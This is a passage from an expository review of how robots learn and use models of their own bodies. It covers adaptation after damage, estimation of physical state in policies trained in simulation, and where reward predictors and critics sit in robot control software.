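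The learned model gave better predictions on the real arm than the manufacturer's calibrated model, but it was not more accurate at reaching. On the 12 targets both could attempt, its median miss was 6.0 mm, against 4.8 mm for the manufacturer's. Feedback from the marker reduced the learned model's median miss over all its targets from 6.2 to 4.3 mm. As with the 2019 arm, correcting the movement along the way made up for some of the model's errors.

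In all these cases, the goal is given as a target position or an obstacle, and pursuing it changes only the joint angles. The task does influence what the designers model. Hu and colleagues trained a second version of their network on images of the arm's tip alone, and the humanoid has a separate model of its left hand, because reaching requires knowing where the hand is. These extra models still predict only the position of a body part.

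### Noticing, diagnosing and relearning after damage

Lipson told Quanta Magazine that after he and Kwiatkowski replaced one part of their robot arm with a deformed one, the arm's tip was 16 cm from where it should have been, compared with a normal error of about 4 cm. The larger error shows that something has changed, but not what.

Chen and colleagues also tried to identify the change. In one test they unplugged a motor, which left its joint stuck at 90°, and in another they attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm. The program searched at random for joint angles at which the old model would predict the arm's observed shape. With the unplugged motor, the search kept returning about 90° for that joint, whatever the command. With the stick, the inferred angles matched the commands, so the program ruled out a motor fault and identified a change in shape.

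The two-link arm shows why it helps to observe the whole body. A fingertip at (30, 15) fitted both a broken forearm and an intact arm whose joint sensors had slipped. The elbow is at (30, 0) in the first case and about (29.6, −5.0) in the second, so an image of the whole arm could distinguish them without a second pose. However, Chen and colleagues' method considers only two explanations and assumes that just one applies. If a motor failed and a link bent at the same time, the inferred angles could be misleading. The team left such cases for later work.

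Relearning usually means continuing to train the old network on new data. Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, do most of the learning before the damage. Their robot is a soft wrist driven by six flexible lattice tubes. The network uses the wrist's pose to predict the forces and torques on it, rather than its shape or motion, so it is a model of the body in a slightly wider sense.

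A lattice can break only in a limited number of places. The team listed 54 possible cuts and burns per tube and recorded about six hours of data from tubes that were intact, cut or burned. One network compresses a list of damage into three numbers, z, and a second predicts the force from the tube's pose P and z. The program then selects 30 representative values of z and combines their predictions:

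force(P) = Σ aᵢ W(P, zᵢ), for i = 1 to 30

W is the second network. After new damage, both networks stay fixed and only the weights aᵢ change, which ordinary least squares finds almost at once. The program doesn't have to identify the damage, so it can also adapt to repairs. When the team glued cut tubes back together, some came out stiffer than before and others softer.

| Robot | Change to the body | What the network predicts | Data and time for relearning |
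|---|---|---|---|
| Arm of 2019 (Quanta Magazine) | Deformed part | Position of the tip | About 10% of the original random movement |
| Arm of Chen and colleagues | Unplugged motor, or added stick | Distance to the arm's surface | 50 views, about 8 minutes |
| Arm of Hu and colleagues | Bent link | Image of the arm | Tested with 10 to 10,000 images |
| Robot with its own camera (*Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*) | Broken leg | The robot's next state | 7,000 steps, about 30 minutes |
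| Soft wrist of Avtges and colleagues | Cuts, burns and repairs | Forces and torques | 60 seconds of data, 4.5 seconds of computing |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others, because the wrist's networks had already been trained on many damaged tubes. Chen and colleagues' network had not been trained on a stuck motor, yet it needed less than 1 percent as many views as in its original training. The wrist also needed an outside source of true forces while it adapted, either a force sensor or a known weight.

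Avtges and colleagues tested the refitted model by mounting the wrist on a robot arm and sliding it along a curved surface, guided only by the predicted forces. The undamaged wrist stayed in contact for 85 percent of the path. After they burned one tube and cut another, the wrist lost contact with the surface before reaching the end. With the refitted model, it again stayed in contact for 85 percent of the path, averaged over three trials.

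These times weaken Koos and colleagues' objection that self-modelling takes too much computation. Models that describe only an arm's shape can't be used to test their other objection, which concerns gaits that fail on a real floor. The robot with its own camera is the better test because its network learns from the robot's actual movement, including any slipping.

### When a self-model beats direct reinforcement learning

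A robot can use its recorded movements to improve a policy for one task directly, or it can first learn a self-model from them and then train the policy on the model's predictions. *Zero Shot Learning on Simulated Robots* (2019) describes the second method. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the self-model instead of the robot, and the policy receives no state from the robot itself until training is over.

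Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared the two methods on six simulated robots of increasing complexity. Both methods received the same number of recorded states and used proximal policy optimization, the algorithm that trained the Go1. With 1,000 states, the self-model's advantage grew with the robot's degrees of freedom, the number of independent movements it could make. A straight line through the results accounted for 90 percent of the variation (R² = 0.90).

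They interpret this as evidence that complexity itself makes self-models valuable, and suggest that the same advantage may have contributed to the origin of human self-awareness. Six robots is a small sample for such a general claim. The robots also differed in more than the number of joints. For instance, a humanoid has a more complex body, but it also has a harder task because it has to balance on two legs.

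The small amount of data also matters, because proximal policy optimization normally needs a great deal of practice and has hardly begun to learn after 1,000 states. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that the benefit is greatest when data are scarce.

The same caution applies to their test on a real four-legged robot with 12 motors. Using 6,000 recorded steps, they report a 3,000 percent improvement over direct learning, but the robot trained directly made almost no progress, which can make the percentage very large. The useful result is that the robot trained with the self-model walked forward and the one trained directly never did. When a simple rhythmic gait generator replaced reinforcement learning, the self-model still helped, but less.

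A self-model is therefore most useful when practice on the real robot has to be limited and several tasks share the same body. If engineers already have a good simulator, as they did for the Go1, a self-model is much less useful because the simulator can provide the practice instead. The self-model regains some of its usefulness if the robot is damaged, because the simulated body then no longer matches the real one.

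The self-model learns the robot's body before any reward is introduced. Kwiatkowski and colleagues removed information about a target position from the robot's state, leaving joint positions and speeds and the trunk's velocity and tilt. After training the self-model, they used forward velocity as the reward for walking and upward velocity as the reward for jumping. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling* also introduces the reward afterwards, using a separate program to compute it from the predicted states.

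In both cases the reward uses numbers that the self-model already produces. A predicted forward velocity of 0.3 m/s adds 0.3 to the reward when the task is walking and nothing when the task is jumping. The self-model's prediction is the same for either task, and the rule that turns it into a score is outside the model.

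## How robots trained in simulation estimate their own state and physics

A planner or training program uses the self-models described so far, which are separate from the controller. A walking policy trained in a simulator usually has no separate self-model, but it still depends on facts about the body that the robot's sensors do not measure.

The simulator computes each new instant of motion from the trunk's speed, the height and contact force of every foot, the friction of the ground and the mass of each part, so a training program can read these values exactly. A physical robot has only its sensors to work from. In principle, it can calculate its trunk's speed by adding up the measured acceleration over time, but the errors add up too. A constant error of 0.05 m/s² puts the speed off by 0.5 m/s after ten seconds.

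The missing facts do leave traces in the joint readings. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, worked with the A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot from the maker of the Go1. Its motors turn a target angle into a torque by the rule

torque = 55 × (target angle − actual angle) − 0.8 × joint speed

A joint that holds up a steady load of 5.5 newton metres therefore settles 0.1 radians, or 5.7°, short of its target. A heavier load or a weaker motor widens the gap. A motor at 90 percent strength leaves a gap of 6.4° under the same load, as does a full-strength motor under 6.1 newton metres, so this reading, like the two-link arm's, fits two different bodies.

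### Training on many bodies at once

Engineers can sidestep the estimation problem by training a policy that works whatever the missing values are. Domain randomisation draws the simulator's physical parameters at random, as Dowdy and Chagas Vaz did with friction and mass, and searches for the policy with the best average result:

maximise over π: average of R(π, λ), with λ drawn from P

Here λ is the list of physical parameters, P is the distribution they are drawn from, and R is the total reward that policy π earns in a simulated world with those parameters. If the real world's parameters fall within the range of P, the physical robot is another variation like those in simulation.

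For *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network on simulated pictures to estimate a cube's orientation. Without random changes to the lighting, textures and camera angles in those pictures, the network's error was 4.0° on simulated pictures and 128.8° on real ones. With these changes, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

The drawback is greater for a walking robot, because one way of walking has to work for both a loaded robot on ice and an unloaded one on concrete. Kumar and colleagues found that a policy trained this way becomes very conservative.

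### Rapid Motor Adaptation

In simulation, Rapid Motor Adaptation gives the policy a summary of physical facts that the robot can't measure directly, and trains a second network to estimate that summary when the policy runs on the robot.

Training has two phases. In the first, the simulator supplies 17 numbers, e. Three give the size and position of the load, 12 give the strength of each motor, and the last two give the friction and local height of the ground. An encoder network, μ, compresses them into eight numbers, z. The policy π combines z with the robot's state x and the previous action to choose the next action:

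z = μ(e)

aₜ = π(xₜ, aₜ₋₁, z)

The state consists of the joint angles and speeds, two tilt angles and a contact signal from each foot. Reinforcement learning adjusts the encoder and the policy together over 1.2 billion simulated steps, which takes about a day on a desktop computer.

The physical robot has no access to e. In the second phase, the team therefore trains an adaptation module, φ, to estimate z from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

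ẑₜ = φ(xₜ₋₅₀, aₜ₋₅₀, …, xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The simulator still provides the true z, whatever the robot does, so the loss is the squared error ‖ẑ − z‖². While the program collects this data, the simulated robot walks with φ's own estimates from the start, when φ is still random. If it walked with the true z, the data would contain only good walking, and φ would not be trained to handle stumbles.

On the real A1, the policy issues commands 100 times a second and φ updates ẑ ten times a second. All the weights stay fixed. The robot adapts because ẑ, which is an input to the policy, changes.

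Fifteen of the 17 numbers describe the body and its load and two describe the ground, but z mixes them. Nobody assigned a meaning to any of z's eight numbers, whereas l2 in the two-link arm always stands for the length of the forearm. The encoder also discards information. Only the reward trains it, so it tends to keep a physical fact if that fact helps the policy earn more. If weak motors and a heavy load call for the same change of gait, the encoder can give both the same z, and φ doesn't need to distinguish them. In Kumar and colleagues' words, z "only encodes how the behavior should change". Everything that enters the encoder is physical, but the reward influences which physical facts z keeps.

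A comparison in simulation supports this design. The team tested each of three separately trained policies 1,000 times, with physical conditions changing at random about once a second.

| What the policy receives about body and ground | Attempts that succeeded | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (domain randomisation alone) | 62.4% | 1.13 m |
| Estimates of the 17 original numbers | 56.5% | 1.17 m |
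| A z tuned by practice in the test conditions | 41.7% | 0.95 m |
| No estimate from φ (module switched off) | 52.1% | 1.15 m |
| ẑ from the adaptation module | 73.5% | 1.34 m |
| The true z | 76.2% | 1.35 m |

Estimating all 17 numbers worked less well than estimating the eight-number summary, which fits the view that the exact physics is hard to recover and unnecessary. The third row is a less fair comparison because that method needed 40,000 steps of practice, during which the conditions kept changing.

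On hardware, the A1 stepped down from a height of 15 cm in 80 percent of attempts. It also carried up to 12 kg, its own weight, although training loads went up to only 6 kg. With the adaptation module switched off, it rarely fell but could not move forward with more than 8 kg. Each of these indoor results comes from about five trials. Outdoors, the robot crossed sand and mud without a failure and descended the steps of a hiking trail in 70 percent of attempts, although its training included no stairs.

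The team also plotted some of the eight numbers in ẑ during two disturbances. When the robot walked onto an oily sheet with plastic-wrapped feet, two of the numbers shifted as it began to slip and stayed shifted after its gait recovered. Another pair shifted when someone threw a 5 kg bag onto its back. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the module detected the slip and the load. Two selected numbers from one run cannot show that a particular number stands for oil or weight, and any function of recent joint readings would change when the robot slips. The tests with the module switched off are better evidence that the robot relies on the estimate.

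Joint readings do not always contain enough information to recover z. Kumar, Li and colleagues tried the method on Cassie, a life-sized two-legged robot, compressing 147 simulator values into a z of eight (*Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots*, 2022). Even with about two seconds of history, φ's error stayed too high, and the policy, which had been trained only with exact values of z, did much worse with φ's estimates.

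The team added a third phase in which φ stays fixed and reinforcement learning continues to train the policy on φ's imperfect estimates, so that it learns to walk despite their errors. In simulated runs of up to 20 seconds, the mean time before a fall rose from 11.4 to 14.0 seconds, compared with 14.2 seconds for a policy given privileged information. With the estimate frozen after the first step, the time dropped to 7.1 seconds. Each average covers only ten runs, but the policy also worked on the real Cassie, which towed a wheeled load of about 40 kg.

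### An estimator with named outputs

In *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator*, Ji, Mun and colleagues (2022) train the policy and the estimator together from the start. Their estimator outputs the trunk's velocity, the height of each foot and the probability that each foot is touching the ground. These outputs have a plain meaning, so an estimated speed of 2 m/s can be checked against a measurement, unlike the third number in z.

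The robot is the Mini Cheetah, a small four-legged machine. Its estimator is a two-layer network that takes the current sensor readings, recent commands and joint errors from the previous 0.06 seconds. The policy receives the estimates along with the sensor readings. After each batch of simulated walking, the program updates the policy with proximal policy optimization and updates the estimator to reduce the squared error between its estimates and the simulator's true values.

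To find out which estimates matter, the team removed them in turn and trained each version four times. The table gives the average rewards. The last column is a penalty for lifting the feet too little, so values closer to zero are better.

| Version | Total reward | Reward for following the requested velocity | Foot-clearance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three estimates | 4.7212 | 2.7595 | −0.1338 |
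| Without velocity | 4.5555 | 2.6643 | −0.1432 |
| Without foot height | 4.7293 | 2.7625 | −0.1504 |
| Without contact | 4.7125 | 2.7543 | −0.1382 |
| No estimator | 4.4577 | 2.6284 | −0.1565 |
| Unnamed summary, as in Rapid Motor Adaptation | 4.4390 | 2.6110 | −0.1447 |

The velocity estimate matters most. Ji and colleagues describe the full system as having the highest reward, but the version without the foot-height estimate has a total reward 0.008 higher. With four training runs each and no reported spread, that difference means little. The foot-height estimate seems to make the robot lift its feet more, since it reduces the clearance penalty by 11 percent. The contact estimate adds little to the final reward but makes training faster and steadier.

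The last row is not a full test of Rapid Motor Adaptation because Ji and colleagues built their own version of it. Their encoder compressed velocity, foot height, contact and sensor readings, but not the load and motor strengths that the A1's encoder received.

Ji and colleagues also tried training the networks in sequence, first a policy that received the true values and then an estimator on that policy's walking. In simulation, the typical error in estimated forward speed was 0.060 m/s with sequential training, compared with 0.024 m/s when the networks trained together. The robot also followed speed commands less closely with sequential training. Ji and colleagues hypothesise that a policy trained with an estimator tends to avoid states in which the estimator is unreliable.

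The mechanism is plausible because a wrong speed estimate leads to a poor command, which lowers the reward, so reinforcement learning makes the movements that led there less frequent. This can happen without any part of the system representing the estimator's reliability. But the results with Cassie suggest another explanation. The sequentially trained policy was never trained with imperfect estimates, and its estimator was never trained on the unusual states that such estimates lead to. Counting how often each policy enters states with large estimation errors would test the hypothesis directly, but Ji and colleagues report no such count.

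On the real robot, a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements, ran alongside the network and estimated velocity more accurately in six of eight comparisons. Even so, the robot followed a forward-speed command more closely with the learned estimator. Its error on normal ground was 0.239 m/s, compared with 0.274 m/s for a policy that relied on the filter. A policy can evidently learn to compensate for estimation errors that were present in training. With slopes added to the training, the robot ran at up to 3.75 m/s, and at 3.54 m/s on a plate more slippery than any ground in the simulator.

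### Contacts and torques in newer systems

More recent systems estimate contact in much greater detail. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory as Ji and colleagues, built a two-legged robot that rolls on 20-inch bicycle wheels. *RAIWAY* contrasts it with a 2025 controller for the small-wheeled robot TRON1, which learned to lift a leg on contact with an obstacle. The bicycle-wheeled robot rolls over obstacles, so its policy needs to respond to where the tyre is touching. A tyre can touch a rock or step at several points at once, and covering a turning wheel with sensors is impractical.

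In simulation, the program records the position and impulse of up to three contacts per wheel. An encoder compresses these records, along with each wheel's height, speed and slip, into a summary l of 32 numbers. A second network infers the summary from the last 20 sensor observations and commands, or 0.2 seconds. The loss is

L = λ ‖l − sg(l̃)‖² + ‖sg(l) − l̃‖²

where l̃ is the inferred summary and sg marks a quantity that the program holds constant while adjusting the other. The second term pulls the inferred summary towards the encoder's. The first pulls the encoder's summary towards what the robot can infer, and its weight λ rises from 0 to 1 during training. This discourages the encoder from storing facts that leave no trace in the sensor readings, which was the difficulty with Cassie. In a final phase, the policy also trains on the inferred summary.

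The robot also has an estimator with named outputs, so the team could compare the two approaches on hardware. The tests were a 16 cm step and a 20-metre route over rocks.

| Controller | Clean ascents of the step, out of 20 | Mean share of rocky route completed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 69% |
| Named estimates only | 14 | 39% |
| Contact summary only | 14 | 83% |
| Both | 20 | 95% |

The named estimates helped on the step, but on their own they made the robot worse on rocks. In a later analysis in simulation, eight of the estimator's ten outputs had larger errors on rocky ground, and the policy had learned to act on those outputs. The ordering on rocks is less certain because the figures average only five runs, which ranged from 5 to 65 percent with named estimates alone.

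The same robot failed seven times out of ten on a granite staircase with 15 cm steps, although it had climbed the taller wooden step every time. The rounded granite edges gave the tyre tread nothing to catch on, and the simulator modelled neither the edges nor the tread. The real tyre also kept about 61 percent of its speed when it bounced, while the simulated tyre never kept more than 30 percent in training. An estimator trained in simulation learns only from the quantities and ranges its designers included, much as the 2006 robot could discover only the kinds of damage its search could represent.

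Arora and Ratha (2026), in *Dynamics Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion via Intrinsic Dynamics Head*, have the policy network predict the robot's own motor torques. Their network for the Go2, another four-legged Unitree robot, has 12 extra outputs, called the intrinsic dynamics head. Training uses the head's prediction τ̂ in two places:

extra loss = α ‖τ − τ̂‖²

extra reward = −w ‖τ − τ̂‖²

Here τ is the torque that the simulated motors apply. The loss improves the head's predictions, and the reward term discourages movements whose torques the head predicts badly. Ji and colleagues suspected that their policy avoided states with unreliable estimates as a side effect of training, whereas this reward term encourages predictability explicitly.

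On the real Go2, mean torque fell from 4.59 to 4.13 newton metres and mechanical power from 16.7 to 14.5 watts, averaged over two runs. The robot does not use the head's predictions, and designers can leave the head out when they install the policy.

One variant casts some doubt on this explanation. When Arora and Ratha set α to zero, the loss no longer trained the head's output weights, so the head was not learning to predict torque. Mean torque still fell further, to 3.82 newton metres, and their headline improvement of 16.8 percent comes from this variant. At least part of the benefit may therefore come from an added penalty on torque rather than a learned model of the robot's dynamics. For example, if an untrained head's outputs are close to zero, the extra reward term amounts to a penalty on large torques.

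### Estimation inside a policy's memory

A network with memory can estimate physical quantities without a separate module and without anyone specifying what to estimate. The best-studied case is OpenAI's robot hand, which has five fingers and 20 motorised joints. The hand had to turn a Rubik's Cube into a requested arrangement, and ordinary software supplied the sequence of moves. The policy received noisy positions of the fingertips and the cube, the angles of the cube's faces and the next goal. Its critic also received exact simulator values. The policy was recurrent, meaning that it carried an internal state from one step to the next.

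Akkaya and colleagues trained their policy with a version of domain randomisation that sets its own ranges. Training starts in a single simulated world. The program repeatedly picks a parameter, such as gravity, fixes it at one end of its current range and measures how well the policy does. It widens the range at that end if the average number of successes is above an upper threshold, and narrows the range if the average is below a lower one. By the end, gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s². The team reasoned that a network of limited size cannot memorise a solution for every world in such wide ranges, so training should favour a policy that identifies which world it is in.

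"Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand" compared automatic and hand-chosen ranges for randomizing the simulation on a simpler task, turning a block to requested orientations, with a maximum of 50 successes in a row. After equally long training, the real hand averaged 13.3 successes with automatic ranges and 2.7 with hand-chosen ones. With automatic ranges and much longer training, it averaged 32.0. On the cube, the best policy completed a full scramble, which is as hard as solving a scrambled cube, in two of ten trials.

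To see what the memory contained, the team trained small separate networks, called probes, to predict from the policy's internal state whether a physical quantity was above or below its average. At the start of an attempt, the probes did little better than guessing. Within seconds, accuracy for the cube's size rose above 80 percent, while accuracy for its mass was only 50 to 60 percent. A finer probe sorted cube size into eight ranges. It gained about 0.9 bits of information in under five seconds, nearly enough to halve the number of plausible ranges, and then levelled off. Akkaya and colleagues infer that the policy stores only as much as it needs, which resembles what the encoder does in Rapid Motor Adaptation. Across four block-turning policies with increasingly wide randomisation, accuracy for cube size rose from 68 to 83 percent.

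A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the policy uses it. The four quantities probed were the cube's size and mass, gravity and the length of the time step, none of which describes the hand. The evidence that the memory also helps with changes to the robot's own body comes from another set of experiments, in which the team interfered with simulated hands while the hands flipped the cube 50 times.

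In undisturbed runs, the first flip was the slowest, and the time per flip settled at about four seconds, 1.6 seconds faster than the first. To keep difficult cases from dropping out and making the average look better, the team timed only runs that reached all 50 flips. They applied each disturbance after the 10th flip and again after the 30th:

- Resetting the memory made the next flip slower, after which the times fell again. It caused almost no failures, probably because the cube was already in a good position.
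- Changing the physics while keeping the memory also slowed the hand, and it caused more failures. The memory now held information about a world that no longer existed.
- Disabling a random joint caused a jump in failures, which then became less frequent over the following flips.

The hand that had a joint disabled partway through never did quite as well as one that started with the joint disabled, and neither matched an intact hand. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the memory may have become fixed on the intact hand, or that the hand that started with the disabled joint did better because it had completed at least ten more flips that way.

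After it was damaged, the 2006 robot fitted a shorter leg in its model, and a person could see the injury there. The hand's policy changed its behaviour without producing a description of the damage that a person could read. The published probes did not test for the disabled joint, so it is unclear whether the policy's memory recorded which joint had failed or only that some movements no longer worked.

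### Distinguishing simulated from real dynamics

If a policy's memory can hold information about gravity or the size of a cube, it might also hold information about whether the physics is simulated. None of the experiments above tested for this, and whether it would count as knowledge about training is a further question. But researchers have trained separate networks to distinguish two sets of dynamics.

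In *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) train a policy in a source world where practice is easy, such as a simulator, for use in a target world where practice is difficult. The program lowers the policy's reward for movements that would not work in the target world. T-Resilience similarly steered its search away from gaits that succeeded only in the model.

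The program collects transitions from both worlds, each consisting of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. One classifier estimates the probability that a complete transition came from the target world. The other makes the same estimate from s and a alone. The correction to the reward is

Δr = ln [ p(target | s, a, s′) / p(source | s, a, s′) ] − ln [ p(target | s, a) / p(source | s, a) ]

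Suppose a joint works in the source world but is broken in the target. The second classifier, which doesn't use the outcome, estimates a 50 percent chance that a command to that joint came from the target. The joint then turns, and the first classifier, which does use the outcome, estimates 10 percent. The correction is ln(0.1/0.9) − ln(0.5/0.5), or about −2.2, so the policy loses reward for using the joint. If the second classifier had also estimated 10 percent, because such commands were rare in the target data, the correction would have been zero. By Bayes' rule, the correction Δr equals ln p_target(s′ | s, a) − ln p_source(s′ | s, a), which compares how likely the outcome is in the two worlds.

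Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots. In the target world, some had a disabled joint and one faced an extra obstacle. Their mathematical analysis assumes that anything that can happen in the target world can also happen in the source world. The obstacle task partly violates this assumption, because the robot can bounce off the obstacle only in the target world, but the method still worked. On three of the four tasks, it matched or beat training directly in the target world while using a fifth to a tenth as much experience from that world.

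In one run, the correction was recorded but left out of the reward for the first 100,000 steps. It fell steadily, which suggests that the policy was learning to depend on the joint that would not work in the target. Once the correction was added to the reward, it rose, reaching zero after about a million steps. By then the classifiers could no longer distinguish the policy's movements in the source world from movements in the target.

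The classifiers can also detect differences in when an attempt ends. In another test, a simulated humanoid received no task reward. Attempts in the source world always lasted 300 steps, while those in the target world stopped when the robot fell. The correction alone trained the humanoid to stay standing for nearly the whole attempt.

All these experiments used a second simulator as the target, so they do not show how well such classifiers would distinguish a physical robot from a good simulation of it. The classifiers are separate from the policy, which never receives their output as input. The classifiers' estimates affect the policy only through the reward during training, and the program returns only the policy at the end.

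## Where reward is represented in a robot's software

Eysenbach and colleagues' program discards its classifiers when training ends, and most walking robots lose their model of reward in the same way. A critic predicts reward while the policy learns in a simulator, and engineers then install the policy on the robot without the critic. But some robots carry a predictor of their own score, and a few use it to choose their movements. The claim that robots contain nothing about reward is therefore true of the standard walking controller but not of all robots.

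### The critic and its removal

The critic estimates the value of a situation s, which is the total reward that the policy can expect from there on:

V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ], for t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here rₜ is the reward t steps later, γ is the discount, and E is the average over possible outcomes if the current policy stays in control. If a robot earns one point for each step of steady walking and nothing after a fall, then with γ = 0.99, as for the Go1, steady walking is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 points.

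Suppose the robot stumbles, and the critic values the stumble at 60. A long step would earn 0.5 points and restore steady walking. A short step would also earn 0.5 points, but it would lead to a situation worth only 5, because the robot would be about to fall. The advantage of a step is

Â = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the situation it leads to. The long step has an advantage of 0.5 + 99 − 60 = 39.5, and the short one 0.5 + 4.95 − 60 = −54.55, so training makes the long step more probable. A value of 60 is correct for a policy that takes the long step 58 percent of the time. As that share grows, the value of the stumble rises towards 99.5 and the long step's advantage shrinks towards zero.

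Mousa, Karavis and colleagues (2025), in *TAR*, give the quantity that proximal policy optimization maximises as the average of

min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â )

where ρ is the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's. The clip function holds ρ within the stated limits. With ε = 0.2, a common setting, this quantity stops growing once the long step's probability has risen from 58 to about 70 percent, so one round of training gains nothing by going further.

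In their system, the critic receives privileged information, including the trunk's true velocity, 187 ground heights, outside forces, friction and the mass of the load. The policy works from proprioception and the requested velocity.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Locomotion for Resource-Constrained Quadrupeds with Exteroceptive Sensing*, Plozza, Apostol and colleagues (2025) train a policy, a critic and a state estimator in simulation for 15 hours, using a reward with 12 terms. They then install the policy and the estimator on a small computer onboard the robot, a modified Go1, where both networks run 50 times a second. The critic and the reward function are not used there.

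Removing the critic may still leave traces of what it learned. Mousa and colleagues use one encoder, the teacher, to process the critic's inputs, and train it partly on errors in predicted value. A second encoder, the student, works from proprioception and learns during training to predict the teacher's output. The student goes onto the robot, which therefore carries a network trained to match a representation built partly to predict reward. Probes like those Akkaya and colleagues used on the robot hand could measure how much information about value reaches the student.

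Mousa and colleagues also propose that the robot keep learning after deployment, without the teacher. The robot would then need a reward again, and the algorithm they suggest, soft actor-critic, requires a critic as well.

### World models that predict reward

Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022), in *DayDreamer*, trained four physical robots without a simulator, including an A1 like the one used for Rapid Motor Adaptation. Their algorithm, Dreamer, learns a world model, which predicts how the robot's situation will change after each action, and trains the policy on those predictions. The world model has four parts:

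- The encoder combines the latest sensor readings with the previous state and action into a compact state s.
- The dynamics network predicts the next s from the current one and an action, without new readings.
- The decoder reconstructs the sensor readings from s.
- The reward network predicts the reward from s.

The A1's readings are its joint angles, orientation and rotation speeds, so the first three parts amount to a body self-model. Training adjusts all four parts together, so errors in predicted reward also influence what s contains. Kwiatkowski and colleagues, by contrast, introduced reward only after the self-model was finished.

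To train the policy, the program predicts 16 steps ahead under the current policy, and the reward network scores each step. A critic estimates what would follow. The program combines the two into a return:

Vₜ = rₜ + γ[ (1 − λ) v(sₜ₊₁) + λVₜ₊₁ ]

Here v is the critic's estimate, and λ sets how much the return relies on later predicted rewards instead of that estimate. Training changes the policy to raise the return. Wu and colleagues do not let this step change the world model, because its predictions would otherwise become too optimistic.

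The A1 started on its back. It rolled onto its feet within five minutes, learned to stand about 20 minutes later, and walked after about an hour. The published learning curve shows a single run. When the team began knocking the robot over with a pole, it learned within ten minutes to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones.

The reward network is not directly involved in choosing actions. The encoder turns the latest readings into s, and the policy turns s into target joint angles. *Intercepting Unauthorized Aerial Robots in Controlled Airspace Using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same arrangement for Dreamer in general, where the trained policy acts but still needs the world model to encode observations. On the A1, a second process runs in parallel and keeps retraining the policy on predicted rewards, so the reward network affects only how the robot moves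 after further training. If that process stopped, the robot could keep walking without predicting reward.

A robot can keep using its body model after training without the reward. In *SkyDreamer*, Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025) trained a racing drone with a version of Dreamer, and it reached 21 m/s. In flight, its world model estimates the drone's position, camera angle and maximum motor speed. The maximum motor speed falls as the battery drains, and the drone adjusts its path accordingly. The history available in flight contains only observations and actions, without the rewards included during training.

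The controller in *Data-Driven Physics Embedded Dynamics with Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupeds* (2026) has a module that predicts both the robot's next state and the reward. The module's loss is the sum of separate squared errors for the next state, the reward, the value and an expert policy's action. When the robot runs, the module's policy only supplies a starting guess for a separate planner.

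In some newer work on robot arms, a separate model assesses success. In *Dream to Remember*, Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) freeze a policy that turns random noise into movements, then train a small steering module to choose the noise. They train the module on a world model's predictions, and a learned classifier uses the predicted states to assess whether the task succeeded.

In simulation, the module learned eight tasks in sequence, and the average success rate rose from 63.7 to 74.8 percent. Fine-tuning the original policy on the same sequence reduced the rate to 11.7 percent. A real Franka arm also improved at three tasks in sequence, with all practice taking place inside the world model. The module needs the current state and the instruction to choose a movement, but not the classifier's output.

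*World-Gymnast* (2026) uses GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, to mark each predicted attempt as a success or a failure. *GroundedDream* (2026) uses a separate reward model and reports that practice inside a world model with corrected physics raised a two-armed robot's success rate by 20 percentage points. With the same reward model but uncorrected physics, the gain was 8 points, so more than half of the improvement came from better predictions of motion.

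### Choosing movements by predicted score

*Ego-Vision World Model for Humanoid Contact Planning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a humanoid that uses predicted reward as it acts. Its planner chooses positions for the hands and a height for the body, and a lower-level controller moves the joints. The team trained the planner's world model on up to a million steps of random movement in simulation, near a ball, a wall or an arch. The model estimates the total reward that will follow an action, an output called Q̂, and the probability that the attempt will end in failure, such as a fall.

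The planner considers 1,024 sequences of four actions at a time and gives each one the score

Ĵ = ¼ (Q̂₁ + Q̂₂ + Q̂₃ + Q̂₄)

If the predicted probability of failure exceeds 0.9, all later values in that sequence count as zero. A sequence with values of 6, 7, 8 and 9 scores 7.5. One that starts with 9 and 9 but leads to a fall scores 4.5, so the planner prefers the first. It then refines the best sequences and carries out the result.

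Liu and colleagues average value estimates over four steps because a single estimate can be badly wrong. On the real robot, the planner braced the hands against a wall after a push, blocked a ball and an unfamiliar box, and lowered the body to pass under an arch. Without Q̂, the planner could not rank its 1,024 predicted futures by how well they served the task.

*DreamAvoid* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots that handle objects. A video model predicts the outcomes of candidate actions, and a value model scores those outcomes while the robot is in use.

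### A stored map of expected speed

A robot can also store expected scores in advance. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) gave a six-legged robot a map of about 13,000 gaits, each with the speed it reached in simulation. The map sorts gaits by the share of time each leg spends on the ground. Five possible values for each of six legs give 15,625 combinations, and the search that built the map found gaits for most of them.

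To build the map, a program repeatedly altered one of the stored gaits and tested the result in simulation. It kept the new gait if it was faster than the one stored for the same pattern of leg use, or if none was stored for that pattern. This took 40 million simulated tests and about two weeks on one computer. The map has to be built only once for each robot design, before any damage.

When the robot's performance drops, it tries a gait that the map rates highly and measures its own speed with a depth camera. A method called Gaussian-process regression then corrects the map. It assumes that similar gaits will have similar errors:

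μ(x) = P(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(m − p)

P(x) is the simulated speed of gait x, and μ(x) is the corrected prediction. The list m holds the speeds measured so far, and p holds the simulated speeds of the same gaits. The vector k records how similar x is to each tested gait, and the matrix K records how similar the tested gaits are to one another.

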